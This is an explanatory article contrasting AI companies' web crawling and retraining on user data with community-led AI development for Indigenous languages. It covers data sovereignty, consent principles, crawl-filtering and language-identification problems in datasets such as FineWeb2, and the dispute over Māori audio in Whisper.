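# Web crawling and retraining on user data versus community-led AI development with Indigenous peoples

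## The two development cycles and what Indigenous peoples claim over their data

Companies that build AI language systems, such as chatbots and machine translators, copy very large numbers of public web pages, which supply much of the text they use to train a model. They then release the model and later retrain it partly on what people typed into it. Researchers and Indigenous organisations have proposed community-led AI development as an alternative for Indigenous languages. In this approach, the people who speak a language decide which tools they want, supervise the gathering of text and speech, and in time learn to run the models themselves. The disagreement between the two approaches is partly technical, because most Indigenous languages have very little text online, and partly about rights. Indigenous peoples claim authority, as peoples, over their languages and knowledge, but the usual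 way of building a model doesn't include asking a people for permission.

In *Harnessing the Power of Artificial Intelligence to Vitalize Endangered Indigenous Languages*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2024) count about 7,000 living languages, including 4,000 that only Indigenous people speak. They cite an estimate that 2,680 of those will probably disappear by the end of the century. The team, from IBM Research Brazil and the University of São Paulo, builds translation tools and writing aids with Indigenous communities in Brazil. It also drew the two ways of developing AI side by side.

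### The standard cycle, with ChatGPT as the example

In the standard cycle, shown in the first diagram, developers crawl the web, train a model, let people use it, collect data from that use, and retrain the model. The last three steps repeat. ChatGPT is a convenient example because its developer, OpenAI, describes its practice in some detail.

The first step is crawling, in which a program follows links and copies the pages it reaches. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists public web pages as one of three sources, alongside data from partner organisations and material from users, paid trainers and researchers. OpenAI chooses what to copy, filters out material such as spam and hate speech, and keeps the rest. The only outside party with a say is the website's owner, who can add an instruction to a file named robots.txt to keep OpenAI's crawler away. That owner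 may be a church, a university or a social media company, and need not belong to the people whose language is on the page.

The next step is training. A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, together with code that uses them to make predictions. OpenAI gives the example of predicting the word that completes "Instead of turning left, she turned". The model's predictions are close to random early in training. After each one, the training software adjusts the weights slightly to make the right word more likely next time, and it repeats this across enormous amounts of text. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* mentions trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The company says the finished model holds no copies of the sentences. It also removes duplicate pages to lower the risk that the model will repeat its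 training data, so it evidently thinks some repetition is possible.

OpenAI then releases the model through a website and an app, on terms that it sets. People's conversations become new data, though users can opt out of having their chats used for training. OpenAI decides how long to keep training data, subject to its own periodic review and to the law. Other companies set different rules. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers its model Claude Opus 5, describes training on chats where the user has chosen to allow it or has sent feedback. It also reports that the text comes to more than ten trillion tokens and that Anthropic's crawler gathered pages from March 2024 to July 2026, so crawling goes on alongside the rest of the cycle.

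OpenAI defends all this as lawful under "legitimate interests", one of the grounds on which European privacy law permits the use of personal data, and argues that translation, education and scientific research all benefit from models that need data on this scale. Outsiders have some control, but each acts alone. A site owner can act for one site, a user for one account, and in some countries a private person can object to the use of their personal details. The procedure gives a language community no way to act as a group.

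### How small a small language is

Anthropic's summary offers Basque, Breton and Korean as examples of languages with comparatively little training data. Korean has tens of millions of speakers. Pinhanez and colleagues found speaker numbers for 444 of the roughly 1,000 Indigenous languages in use in the Americas, and the spread looks like this:

| Speakers | Languages in the Americas | Of these, in Brazil | Examples |
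|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1 million | 6 | 0 | Guarani (6.5 million), Southern Quechua (5 million) |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 27 | 0 | Yucatec Maya (890,000), Navajo (170,000) |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 54 | 5 | Cree (96,000), Tikuna (47,000), Nheengatu (20,000) |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 114 | about 35 | Choctaw (9,600), Guarani Mbya (6,000), Mohawk (3,900) |
| 100 to 1,000 | 111 | 69 | Chocho (810), Nambikwara (573), Koyukon (300) |
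| Up to 100 | 132 | 112 | |

More than half of the 444 languages have fewer than 1,000 speakers, although counts for the smallest are notoriously imprecise. The 33 largest already have reasonable support from translators and word processors. The Brazilian team focuses on the 168 languages with between 1,000 and 100,000 speakers. Linguists have usually written enough about these languages to make text tools possible, and enough of their speakers use phones and social media to want such tools. For smaller languages, the team expects AI to help mainly with documentation.

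A community of 6,000 people cannot supply trillions of words, so developers building a model for its language have to adapt an existing one. This existing model, called a base model, has already been trained on large general data. Developers adapt it by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a small dataset for a particular language or task, starting from its weights instead of random ones. For Guarani Mbya, the researchers fine-tuned a high-quality translator between German and English on sentences from dictionaries, schoolbooks and folk tales. They think translators for such languages are feasible only because other developers have made large pre-trained models openly available. The two cycles are therefore not fully separate, since a community-led project will often begin with a base model produced by the standard cycle.

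### The community-led cycle

A developer who lacks data can ask the community for some in return for a tool later. Pinhanez and colleagues found this very difficult because it is hard to explain how AI is built and many communities already distrust research projects.

An Indigenous community that hears a new request for recordings may reasonably wonder who will have them in thirty years. The Māori scholar Linda Tuhiwai Smith wrote in 1999 that "research" is "probably one of the dirtiest words in the Indigenous world's vocabulary" (quoted by Pinhanez and colleagues). The usual charge is that research has been extractive, with outsiders taking away knowledge, recordings or samples and bringing little back. *Data Findability, Governance, and Community Engagement for Māori Research Data Sovereignty* (Brown, West and colleagues, 2026) makes this charge against universities in New Zealand, which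 have long gathered data about Māori with little thought for how the benefits would return to them. These universities also have no internal way to track the data, so they do not know how much of it they hold.

Pinhanez and colleagues therefore propose a cycle that puts use before data collection. They arrived at it after running workshops with Guarani Mbya school students. In the first step, which they call initialization, developers build a starter model with the community's approval, using what linguists and others have already published, such as dictionaries, grammars, theses and books. The starter model may be poor, but it is meant to give people something to try, so that the community benefits at once and can judge from experience what it wants.

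The diagram has community use at its centre, with two loops running out from it. In the short-term loop, as in most AI development, people use the tool, and developers collect data and retrain the model, but the community takes part in the key decisions and strictly supervises the work. The data is private and belongs to the community, and developers may use it only with authorisation. The long-term loop involves less software work. The community and its partners set up data governance, meaning the rules and bodies that determine who may see the data and for what purpose. They also train local people, aiming for model appropriation, the point at which the community can run, change and govern the model without the original developers.

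Both cycles retrain models on what users write, so a sentence that a student types today may shape next year's model in either. They differ in who authorises the retraining and who owns the result. In the standard cycle, the company authorises it, under terms that each user accepts, and owns the new model. In the community-led cycle, the community authorises it and owns the data from the start, but gains control of the model only later, if the long-term loop succeeds. Until then, outsiders have most of the skills and probably the computers too, so the community relies heavily on them to keep their word. Pinhanez and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that they still had to show that this approach is feasible, useful and efficient.

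### Indigenous data sovereignty

The second cycle is based on Indigenous data sovereignty, the claim that Indigenous peoples have the right to govern data about their people, lands, languages and knowledge. *Operationalizing the CARE and FAIR Principles for Indigenous data futures* (Carroll et al., 2021) counts information and knowledge in any format as Indigenous data if it affects Indigenous peoples, individually or collectively, so recorded songs and printed grammars are included.

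According to Brown and colleagues, the laws of the people whom data concerns should govern it, rather than the laws of the state where it is stored. On this view, a company that copies a page to a data centre abroad gains no authority over the data. The right is also mainly collective. Kukutai (2024), in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*, explains that many Māori regard data as a modern taonga, or treasure, and that the Treaty of Waitangi of 1840 upholds Māori authority over such treasures. Ordinary privacy law fits this collective claim poorly because it protects identifiable persons. For example, the people who tell a folk tale may regard it as belonging to all of them, even if it names no living person.

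Advocates cite the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted on 13 September 2007, as international support. Article 31 gives Indigenous peoples the right to maintain, control, protect and develop their cultural heritage, traditional knowledge and traditional cultural expressions, including seeds, medicines, oral traditions, literatures, designs and games. It also gives them a right to intellectual property over all of these, and obliges states to work with them on measures to protect these rights. Article 13 gives them the right to revitalise, use and pass on their languages.

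Article 31 mentions neither data nor consent. Extending its protection of heritage to data is an interpretation, but a reasonable one, since a file of transcribed stories is a collection of oral traditions. Other articles address consent. Article 11, for example, requires states to offer redress for cultural and intellectual property taken without it. The Declaration is a resolution, not a treaty, which weakens it in court. *Free, prior and informed consent* (2018), a study by the Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, a UN advisory body, argues, however, that the Declaration creates no new rights and only spells out what existing human rights treaties mean for Indigenous peoples. National law often lags behind, and Kukutai notes that even New Zealand has no Māori data sovereignty law.

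### Free, prior and informed consent

Free, prior and informed consent is agreement that a people gives without pressure, before an action, and with knowledge of its consequences. The Expert Mechanism sets conditions for each term. Consent is free only if nobody coerces or manipulates the community, and the community chooses its own representatives and helps shape the consultation. It is prior only if talks begin while the project is still an idea and the people have time to decide in their own way. It is informed only if they receive an account, in a language they understand, of the project's size, pace, scope, possible harms and reversibility. They may also need money and training to handle technical issues. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization's *Free, Prior and Informed Consent (FPIC)* adds that a people may withhold or withdraw consent at any point.

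Governments and Indigenous peoples have argued about this standard mostly in relation to land and natural resources. Miole and Park, writing in the United Nations' magazine *UN Chronicle* (2026), want to apply it in full to AI, with consent at the design, deployment, evaluation and revision of a system. They also want institutions to ask questions such as "who has the power to say no".

The main texts do not fully agree on who can give this kind of consent. The Expert Mechanism holds that it protects collective rights, so individual members of a community cannot hold or exercise it. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (2019) recognise both collective and individual rights to it. Suppose a Navajo speaker leaves the training option switched on in a chatbot. On the first view, this person has made a private choice about some chats, and the Navajo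 people have consented to nothing. On the second, the choice counts as that person's share of the consent, but the Navajo people as a whole still have not consented.

### The CARE principles

CARE stands for Collective benefit, Authority to control, Responsibility and Ethics. An international group of researchers drafted the principles at a workshop in Botswana in November 2018, and the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, a network that promotes Indigenous control of data, published them in 2019. They were a reply to the open-data movement and its FAIR principles, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. The Alliance objected that FAIR deals with the qualities of a dataset and does not address who has power over whom. Brown and colleagues point out that FAIR data need not be open to everyone, so the two sets of principles can work together.

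Collective benefit means that Indigenous communities should share fairly in any value others create from their data. Authority to control covers consent and a people's right to access data about itself. Responsibility means that those who work with the data must show openly how their work helps the people concerned, and must help build an Indigenous data workforce and digital infrastructure. The long-term loop of Pinhanez and colleagues comes close to a plan for doing this. Ethics makes Indigenous rights and wellbeing the first concern at every stage. It also covers future uses, so a dataset should carry a record of its source, the reason for collecting it, and the limits on its reuse.

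CARE is a minimum standard, and in *CARE Directs Us Home* (2025) the Global Indigenous Data Alliance asks outsiders to put local Indigenous rules first wherever they exist. First Nations in Canada, for example, had their own principles of ownership, control, access and possession (OCAP) before CARE. The Alliance's list of local resources includes the Kaitiakitanga licence, a Māori guardianship licence for data. The Alliance also wants institutions to apply CARE to data they have already collected, which for AI developers would include the pages their crawlers copied years ago.

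## How web crawling works for a language with few pages

Crawling has so far produced very little text for most small languages, and for some of them, most of the text collected is in another language. Whether crawling can produce a usable dataset is a technical question, separate from whether developers have the right to copy an Indigenous people's web pages.

Most AI companies publish little about how they process crawled pages. The dataset FineWeb2 is better documented. Researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and datasets, and the Swiss university EPFL built it with a single automatic procedure that yielded 20 terabytes of text in more than 1,000 languages other than English (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025, *FineWeb2*). They released the code and data and reported their failures in detail, so their paper is a good guide to what a careful crawl can do.

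### From web page to training text

The first step is to fetch the pages. The team started with 96 snapshots, dating from summer 2013 to April 2024, from Common Crawl, a project that regularly copies public web pages and gives the copies away. A crawl of public pages misses whatever people write elsewhere, which may be most of the writing in a small language. When Pinhanez and colleagues held workshops at a Guarani Mbya high school, they found that students were always messaging each other and reading social media, but almost never in Guarani Mbya. Some did use it in the online game Free Fire, as a code that other players couldn't follow, but Common Crawl doesn't include game chat.

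Next, software extracts the text from each page, dropping menus and other clutter. FineWeb2's extraction step works on HTML, the format of ordinary web pages, so it leaves out text in other formats. This matters for Nheengatu, an Amazonian language whose largest modern text, a translation of the Brazilian constitution, is a PDF of a printed book. Fifteen Indigenous translators spent two years on it, and Brazil's Supreme Court and National Council of Justice published it in 2023. Carraro, Zevallos and colleagues (2026), in *The Constitution Speaks Nheengatu*, had to write special software to match its articles with the Portuguese ones. (They estimate that Nheengatu has 6,000 to 10,000 speakers, while Pinhanez and colleagues give 20,000.) African languages have the same problem on a larger scale. Marivate (2026), in *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation*, describes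 vast amounts of text in physical archives or in digital formats that are hard to use.

The third step is language identification, in which software predicts the language of each page. The team set aside the English pages, about 40% of the total, and ran the rest through GlotLID, an identifier with labels for 1,880 languages. If an identifier has no label for a language, its pages are either lost or labelled as another language. GlotLID also gives each prediction a confidence score, and the team dropped pages that scored too low. Even for Swahili, which has tens of millions of speakers, a cut-off of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 removed almost 65% of the pages. A model trained on the remaining pages scored 10.9% on a set of tests instead of 8.8%.

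The next steps are removing duplicates and then filtering, although developers usually filter first. The FineWeb2 software finds near-copies by comparing runs of five words, groups pages that share many of them, and keeps one page from each group. If five mission websites carry the same translation of the Gospels, a language that seemed to have five sources may have only one.

Filters then remove pages that look like junk. For example, a page must have at least 50 words and include at least two of the language's most common words, called stopwords (such as "the" in English). The 50-word minimum is the same for every language, which puts languages such as Inuktitut at a disadvantage because a single long word can express what takes a sentence in English. The team adjusted other limits to each language, such as the average length of a word. They based many of these on the language's edition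 of Wikipedia or, if it had none, on the text used to train GlotLID. A poor Wikipedia edition can therefore make the filters less accurate as well as lower the quality of the data.

In the last step, training, software called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens. It works best on languages in which its designers had plenty of text. On Wikipedia text, Penedo and colleagues found that the tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3 model used an average of 1.4 tokens per word for English, 2.1 for Swahili and about 10 for Telugu, which has its own script. A sentence takes more computing to process when its words are split into more tokens.

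The FineWeb2 team tested each step of its procedure by training models with and without that step, on at least 29 billion tokens per language. It could do this only for larger languages, of which Swahili and Telugu had the least data. Very small languages have too little text to train on and no set of tests to score the result, so these experiments don't show whether the smallest parts of FineWeb2 improve a model.

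### Recognising a rare language

Language identification causes the most trouble for small languages. Pinhanez and colleagues describe a 2023 test in which Cavalin and colleagues built identifiers for seven Brazilian Indigenous languages. They used a support vector machine, a standard method for sorting items into classes, and gave it only the words in each text, without their order. The training text came from Bible translations, since few other texts exist in all seven languages.

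The team then tried the identifiers on text from other sources. When every sample was in an Indigenous language, accuracy ranged from 37.3% to 91.7%, depending on the test set. Most text that a crawler finds is in Portuguese, English and other large languages, so the team also ran a more realistic test with a high proportion of such text, and the results were "much worse".

Part of the reason is vocabulary, since the New Testament doesn't cover subjects like school timetables or mobile phones. Spelling matters too. Carraro and colleagues found at least four spelling traditions for Nheengatu in their written sources. The missionaries who translated the New Testament used one and the translators of the constitution used another, so an identifier trained on words in the first may not recognise them in the second. In the team's training data, ignoring accents, 13.9% of the different Nheengatu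 words appeared in more than one spelling. These were mostly common words and made up 70.3% of the running text. In the matching Portuguese text, the figures were 1.7% and 31.8%. Even within the constitution, the word for "states" appears 63 times as *istadu-ita* and 23 times as *istadu-itá*.

Many language identifiers were never trained on a given small language. *DIVERS-Bench* (2025) compares eight identifiers across many languages, and for small ones the scores tend to be all or nothing. On Limbu, a Himalayan language, GlotLID and one other identifier got a perfect score and the other six got zero. On Lohorung, a language from the same region, all eight got zero, though the test had only eight samples of it. Adding languages to an identifier's list is therefore an improvement, but each added language is also another label that the software can attach to the wrong page.

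### Why a small error rate is not small enough

An identifier can be very accurate and still return mostly wrong pages, because pages in other languages vastly outnumber those in a rare language. As an illustration, suppose a crawl has one billion pages, of which 100 are in the target language. The identifier correctly labels 90% of the pages in that language (its recall) and wrongly gives the same label to one in every 100,000 pages in other languages (its false-positive rate).

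In a crawl with 100 pages in the target language and a billion others, a language classifier that finds 90 of the 100 and mislabels about 10,000 of the others will give a developer roughly 10,090 pages. Fewer than 1% of them will be in the right language.

The share of labelled pages that are right is called precision. Penedo and colleagues give the general formula, where *x* is the proportion of the whole crawl that is in the target language:

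precision = (*x* × recall) ÷ (*x* × recall + (1 − *x*) × false-positive rate)

In the example, *x* is 0.0000001 and precision is about 0.9%. With the same identifier and a language that has 50 million pages in the crawl, the search returns 45 million correct pages and about 9,500 wrong ones, for a precision of 99.98%. Precision is higher only because the language has more pages.

Better recall would hardly help the rare language. If the identifier found all 100 pages instead of 90, precision would still be about 1%. To make even half of the folder correct, the developer would have to cut the false-positive rate to about 1 in 11 million.

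Ordinary tests don't reveal the problem because they usually include similar amounts of each language. On a test with 10,000 pages in the target language and 10,000 in others, this identifier would look almost perfect, because it would find 9,000 of the target-language pages and most likely mislabel none of the others.

In practice, most mistakes come from large languages that resemble the small one, whereas the example treats every foreign page as equally likely to be misidentified. Language identifiers usually look at short sequences of letters, and Bavarian shares many of these with German. Penedo and colleagues found that pages in the wrong language sometimes made up more than 90% of the data for small languages with a large relative. A language with distinctive spelling or its own script may have a false-positive rate far below 1 in 100,000, and its data can be quite clean.

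### What a crawl brings back

Researchers had used crawled text in small languages for years before anyone read much of it. Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) published the first large audit, *Quality at a Glance*. They recruited 51 volunteers, who looked at up to 100 lines from each of 205 single-language collections in five well-known datasets. Fifteen of the samples had no correct sentences. Some lines were broken characters or product codes, and others were in the wrong language, such as an Irish sentence labelled as Zaza, a language of Turkey.

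The worst results came from parallel data, which pairs sentences with their translations. In the parallel dataset CCAligned, fewer than half the sentence pairs were acceptable in 44 of the 65 languages the volunteers checked. In WikiMatrix, drawn from Wikipedia, the same was true of 19 of the 20 languages checked. Even volunteers who did not know the language could easily spot many of these errors.

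The audit also shows why developers could miss these problems. In mC4, which Google used to train a model for 101 languages, 93% of sentences were correct when the researchers weighted each language by its size, but 72% were correct when they counted every language equally. A developer who samples mC4 at random mostly sees sentences from large languages and concludes that the data is good. The percentages are rough because the volunteers concentrated on the smallest collections and read few lines from each, but a collection without a single correct sentence in the sample is clearly bad.

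FineWeb2 is four years newer and much more carefully made, but it still has very few pages for many languages. It has 1,868 collections, each for one language in one script. Russian, the largest, has nearly 700 million pages. Only 203 collections have 10,000 pages or more, and 642 have 100 or fewer.

Some of the larger collections are odd too. The Middle High German collection is among the 80 largest, with 506 million words, and has a larger file size than the Welsh one. People stopped writing Middle High German around 1500, so most of the text is presumably not Middle High German.

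In 1,320 of the 1,868 collections, or about 70%, more than half the pages come from websites devoted to the Bible or from Wikipedia and its sister projects. Most of these pages come from the Bible sites. Penedo and colleagues sorted pages by website and did not read them all, so "Bible" includes everything on the Jehovah's Witnesses' site, even magazine articles. The list of Bible sites also includes separate sites for Bibles in Aboriginal and Torres Strait languages.

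Penedo and colleagues accept two possible reasons for so much scripture. Churches have put the Bible online in many languages that have little else there. Developers also had to train language identifiers on whatever clean text they could find, which was often only the Bible. An identifier trained this way is good at spotting more scripture but may miss a recipe or a football report in the same language. The 70% figure doesn't show how much each reason contributes. To find out, speakers would have to search the web for pages in their language and check how many of them the crawl had labelled correctly.

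Other text does exist, at least for Nheengatu. Carraro and colleagues assembled 14,500 sentence pairs from the constitution, dictionaries, schoolbooks and transcribed conversations, and only 0.2% of the corpus is religious. They tracked down each source separately and recorded where every pair came from, a very different method from web crawling.

Marivate writes that reliance on scraped religious texts and government proceedings caused "severe domain mismatch", meaning that the training text was unlike the text people wanted the software to handle. For example, a speaker might need to translate a letter from a clinic using a model trained mostly on scripture.

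### Machine translation, Wikipedia and the next crawl

Wikipedia, the other main source, has editions in more than 340 languages, but some of the small ones have few or no fluent editors. In 2025, volunteers on four African-language editions told *MIT Technology Review* that they estimated 40% to 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. People who didn't speak Greenlandic wrote nearly every article in the Greenlandic edition, which has since shut down.

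Larger Wikipedia editions also have trouble with AI translations. Holwerda (2026), in *“AI” translations are ruining Wikipedia*, cites a report by the news site 404 Media that Wikipedia editors restricted a number of contributors who were paid to translate articles with AI, after finding invented facts in the translations. The editors could find these errors because they could read both versions, but a small edition may have nobody to check.

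A bad translation can then get into the next model's training data. Suppose a well-meaning volunteer who doesn't speak the language translates an English article with a tool that is weak in it, and posts the result, which has the right words with the wrong endings. A crawler copies the page, and the language identifier labels it correctly because the words do belong to the language. The page would have little effect among the hundreds of millions in English, but in a collection of 80 it is more than 1% of the pages the next model learns the language from. That model makes the same mistakes, another volunteer uses it to write more articles, and the next crawl picks those up too.

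Wikipedia can also cause errors in the tools that sort crawled text. Penedo and colleagues found two terabytes of text labeled as Dagbani, a language of northern Ghana with about a million speakers and little presence online. Most of it was English and German. The stopword filter should have removed these pages, but it removed very little because its list of common Dagbani words was full of English ones. The software had compiled that list from the Dagbani Wikipedia, where editors often paste in English articles, meaning to translate them later. Developers often train language identifiers on Wikipedia as well, which may be why the software mistook English for Dagbani in the first place.

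There is good evidence for each step of the loop, but not for its overall effect on small languages. The Dagbani case involved untranslated English rather than bad machine translation, and the FineWeb2 team trained no models on the smallest languages, so they could not measure how much harm a few hundred faulty articles do. FineWeb2's data also ends in April 2024, before much of the recent growth in AI-written text, and Anthropic, for one, has kept crawling since then.

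### What better filters have fixed

Some of these errors were easy to repair. For Dagbani, the team cleaned the Wikipedia editions by removing notes and references, articles in the wrong script, and any article that the identifier classified as English with more than 70% confidence. They then compiled a new stopword list from the cleaned text. With this list, the filter removed more than 99% of the supposed Dagbani text.

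The team also made a list of telltale words for each language. A word went on a language's list if more than 85% of its occurrences in the sample texts of all the languages were in that language's sample. The software checked whether each page had at least one word from the list. By this measure most languages had very little foreign text, but in about a third of roughly 1,900 languages, more than 10% of pages had no telltale word. For those languages the team dropped such pages, unless the web address suggested that they were in the right language. This exception kept pages in Nigerian Pidgin, which shares so much vocabulary with English that few words are distinctive enough for its list.

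To see how well this worked, the researchers had native speakers label 2,000 random pages in each of three languages. Gilaki is an Iranian language close to Persian, and the other two also have a large relative. The page counts here follow from the percentages that Penedo and colleagues report:

| Language | Right pages before | Right pages after | Wrong pages before | Wrong pages after | Precision before | Precision after |
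|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gilaki | 42 | 40 | 1,958 | 107 | 2.1% | 27.2% |
| Bavarian | 1,389 | 1,358 | 611 | 73 | 69.5% | 94.9% |
| Moroccan Arabic | 35 | 31 | 1,965 | 718 | 1.8% | 4.1% |

The filter more or less solved the problem for Bavarian. For Gilaki, it removed almost 95% of the wrong pages and only two of the right ones, but wrong pages still outnumber right ones by more than two to one. It did little for Moroccan Arabic because the identifier's training data did not represent the language well. FineWeb2 lists about 2.4 million pages of Moroccan Arabic. If the 4.1% holds for all of them, fewer than 100,000 are actually in Moroccan Arabic.

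The right-hand pages in this audit also include only those that the identifier had labelled correctly. If the identifier labelled a Gilaki page as Persian, the page never reached the word list, and no later filter could recover it.

A word list cannot catch bad translation either, because a machine-translated article full of real Greenlandic words would pass however badly it combined them. A good page might fail if its author used a spelling missing from the sample text, which is a real risk for a language like Nheengatu. Stricter rules, such as requiring several telltale words per page, could help filter out foreign text. Penedo and colleagues considered this but noted that someone would have to tune the rule by hand for each language and that it might remove more good pages.

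Knowledge of the particular language helps even where text is plentiful. FineWeb2 produced better models than earlier multilingual datasets in 11 of the 14 languages tested. In some languages, though, it produced worse models than a dataset that specialists, often native speakers, had designed for that language alone.

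## Who can give permission for text and speech found online

Developers can use better filters to identify pages in Gilaki or Nheengatu, but not to determine whether anyone had the right to offer those pages as training data. Companies that crawl the web generally treat publication as permission.

### The argument from public availability

Set out in steps, the case for crawling without permission is short:

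1. Text and recordings on the open web are public.
2. Anyone may read or listen to public material.
3. Training a model is a kind of reading.
4. Therefore a developer needs nobody's permission to train on this material.

The argument that developers need no permission to train AI on text and speech found online has some merit. A person can learn Māori from the radio and then teach it for money without owing the station anything. OpenAI says that its finished models keep no copies of the sentences they learned from, which makes training look more like learning than copying. Guy Morrow (2026) notes in *Australia's new copyright laws make AI companies pay* that Singapore expressly allows developers to train on copyrighted work without permission, and that the United States allows it where the training counts as "fair use".

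The person who made a page public may have had no authority to do so. Suppose a linguist recorded an elder's account of her clan's origins in 1965 for use in the local school, and a university archive later inherited the tapes, digitised them and put them online in 2010. The archive owns the tapes, but neither the elder nor the clan ever agreed to worldwide publication, and the archive can't pass on a permission it never received. A developer whose crawler copies the file won't know this, because the file includes no record of what the elder agreed to.

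Mission websites are more mixed. A church that paid for a translation of the Gospels has a good claim to publish it, and the stories in it are not the people's own knowledge. But if the site also carries a missionary's notes on healing practices or burial songs, the church had no more right to license those than the archive had to license the account of the clan's origins. Much of the crawled text in small languages is scripture, so the objection probably covers less of it than one might expect.

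Broadcasters usually have the right to air a programme, but they air it for listeners. Te Hiku Media is a charitable broadcaster and technology organisation that belongs to five iwi (tribes) in the far north of New Zealand. Its technologist Keoni Mahelona (2022), in *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages*, advised other communities to start a radio station but to keep their recordings off "free" platforms such as YouTube and Facebook.

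Permission to listen to a recording also doesn't necessarily include permission to build something with it. In 2024 Te Hiku arranged to receive broadcast recordings for its work on Māori language tools, and RNZ's *Media collaboration to develop Māori language tools* (2024) lists the conditions. The recordings had to have already aired and be free of restrictions. Nobody could make money from access to them, and any rebroadcast or reuse had to stay within what the parties had agreed. The terms also called for a review of how well the tools handled dialect and names that people no longer use. If public availability were enough to give permission, none of these terms would have been necessary, because anyone with a radio could have heard the programmes.

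Whether training counts as reading depends on which features one compares. Both involve drawing patterns from many examples. But reading adds to one person's knowledge, while training gives a developer a product that it owns and that can serve millions of people. In *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge* (2026), Hill reports that the Māori technologist Amber Craig objects to this in particular, warning that companies will take the value of Māori data offshore and then sell it back to Māori as information about their own knowledge and ancestry.

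Scale also makes the technology useful, so it can't be an objection by itself. Peter-Lucas Jones, Te Hiku's chief executive, accepts that generative AI can "absolutely assist" in reviving Indigenous languages. He told Chandran (2023), in *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages*, that he was concerned about a non-Māori organisation, OpenAI, rolling out a speech model in the Māori language.

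### Whisper and its 1,381 hours of Māori

OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model that transcribes many languages and translates them into English, in September 2022. OpenAI trained it on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, of which 1,381 hours, or about 0.2%, were in Māori. Te Hiku trained its first speech recogniser on less than a third of that amount of Māori, nearly 400 hours that speakers had contributed in a community campaign.

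OpenAI published Whisper's weights and the code to run it, so anyone could download and adapt the model. But it did not publish the audio, so outsiders can't find out which stations, archives or channels the Māori audio came from. Nor can they check whether all of it is in Māori, which is a reasonable doubt because software often mislabels text in small languages.

By early February 2023, the team at Papa Reo, Te Hiku's language technology project, had published a response, *OpenAI’s Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023). It began by observing that hardly anyone had mentioned Whisper, while critics were attacking image generators such as Stable Diffusion for appropriating artists' work. The software developer Simon Willison (2023) picked out the essay's main questions: where the developers got their Indigenous data, who gave them access to it,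 and who gave them the right to make a derived work from it and then open-source the result. The team also asks these questions about FLEURS, a public set of recorded sentences in many languages.

The public-availability argument establishes only that people can access a recording. A stranger can hear a recording uploaded to YouTube but can't tell from the upload how it came to be there, and it is hard to see how the uploader could have licensed a speech model that nobody had yet thought of. When Chandran asked OpenAI about this, the company did not respond. Its website said that it worked with industry leaders and policymakers to develop AI in a trustworthy way, but that statement didn't mention the people whose speech OpenAI had used.

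The Papa Reo team also fine-tuned Whisper for Māori and New Zealand English on recordings that Te Hiku looks after under its Kaitiakitanga licence. Best of AI's *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in colonisation*, a summary of the essay, reports a large improvement in word error rate but gives no figures. The fine-tuned model also added punctuation and followed the speakers' exact words more closely.

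They decided not to put it into service. According to Best of AI, they were concerned about extractive data practices and the potential harm to Indigenous languages. In Te Hiku's later paper, *Fit for our purpose, not yours*, Duncan, Leoni and colleagues give a similar reason in general terms, writing that data sovereignty compels them to use data "collected with proper permissions". Te Hiku trained its own models from scratch.

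One can fairly object that the refusal returned nothing to anyone. The 1,381 hours were already in the model, OpenAI lost nothing, and Māori users went without a tool that evidently worked. But a broadcaster that asks its own elders for permission would find it awkward to run its service on recordings whose owners nobody had asked, and the elders might trust it less. Community-led projects differ on which existing models they will use. Pinhanez and colleagues built their Guarani Mbya translator on an openly available German–English model, although that model contained no Guarani Mbya, so none could have been taken from the community.

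Others have used Whisper without such hesitation. Hugging Face's *Whisper Small Maori* page describes a small version of the model that a user fine-tuned on the Māori part of FLEURS. Its word error rate is 30.5%, or roughly three errors for every ten words spoken. The page's "intended uses" section contains only a note that more information is needed.

FLEURS shows that the consent of individual speakers guarantees little. Professional translators translated sentences from Wikipedia articles, and people then read the translations aloud. When Duncan and colleagues marked the Māori part as they would a student's work, they found beginners' grammar, misplaced macrons (the marks for long vowels), and a word for physical or emotional heaviness used to describe traffic. They could hear only four speakers, two of whom pronounced the language poorly. Presumably everyone involved had agreed to take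 part, but no Māori body had checked the result, and any developer can now train on the mistakes.

In *Māori language governance & removal*, the Hugging Face user mmitchell later proposed that the developers work with Māori to establish how their data may be used, and release Whisper again without Māori in its training set. Someone replied that the request was posted on the page for an English-only version of Whisper, and pointed to the multilingual one. Only OpenAI could retrain the model, because it had not published the training audio.

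### Opting out

If developers can't practically ask permission beforehand, they can at least let people refuse. The Canadian law professor Michael Geist (2026) explains that Article 4 of the European Union's copyright directive permits text and data mining, the legal term for using software to analyse large amounts of material, unless the rights holder has expressly reserved the right in a machine-readable form. The most familiar form is a robots.txt file.

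Only a website's owner can edit its robots.txt file, so for the 1965 tapes, the university can block a crawler and the clan can't. A radio station that uploads its programmes to YouTube can't edit YouTube's file either. Each refusal also covers only one site. If three archives hold copies of the same songs and two of them block the crawler, the developer can still get the songs from the third.

An opt-out also does nothing about copies already made, such as those Common Crawl made in 2013. To prevent copying, someone has to know that crawlers exist, know which ones to block, and act before they arrive. A community with few computers and no web administrator would find this hard, and under an opt-out rule its silence counts as permission. Free, prior and informed consent instead requires the developer to approach the community while the project is still an idea.

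Finally, robots.txt is too crude a signal for conditions like RNZ's. A site owner can use it to keep a particular crawler out of all or part of a site, but not to allow a speech recogniser for schools while forbidding a synthetic voice for advertisements.

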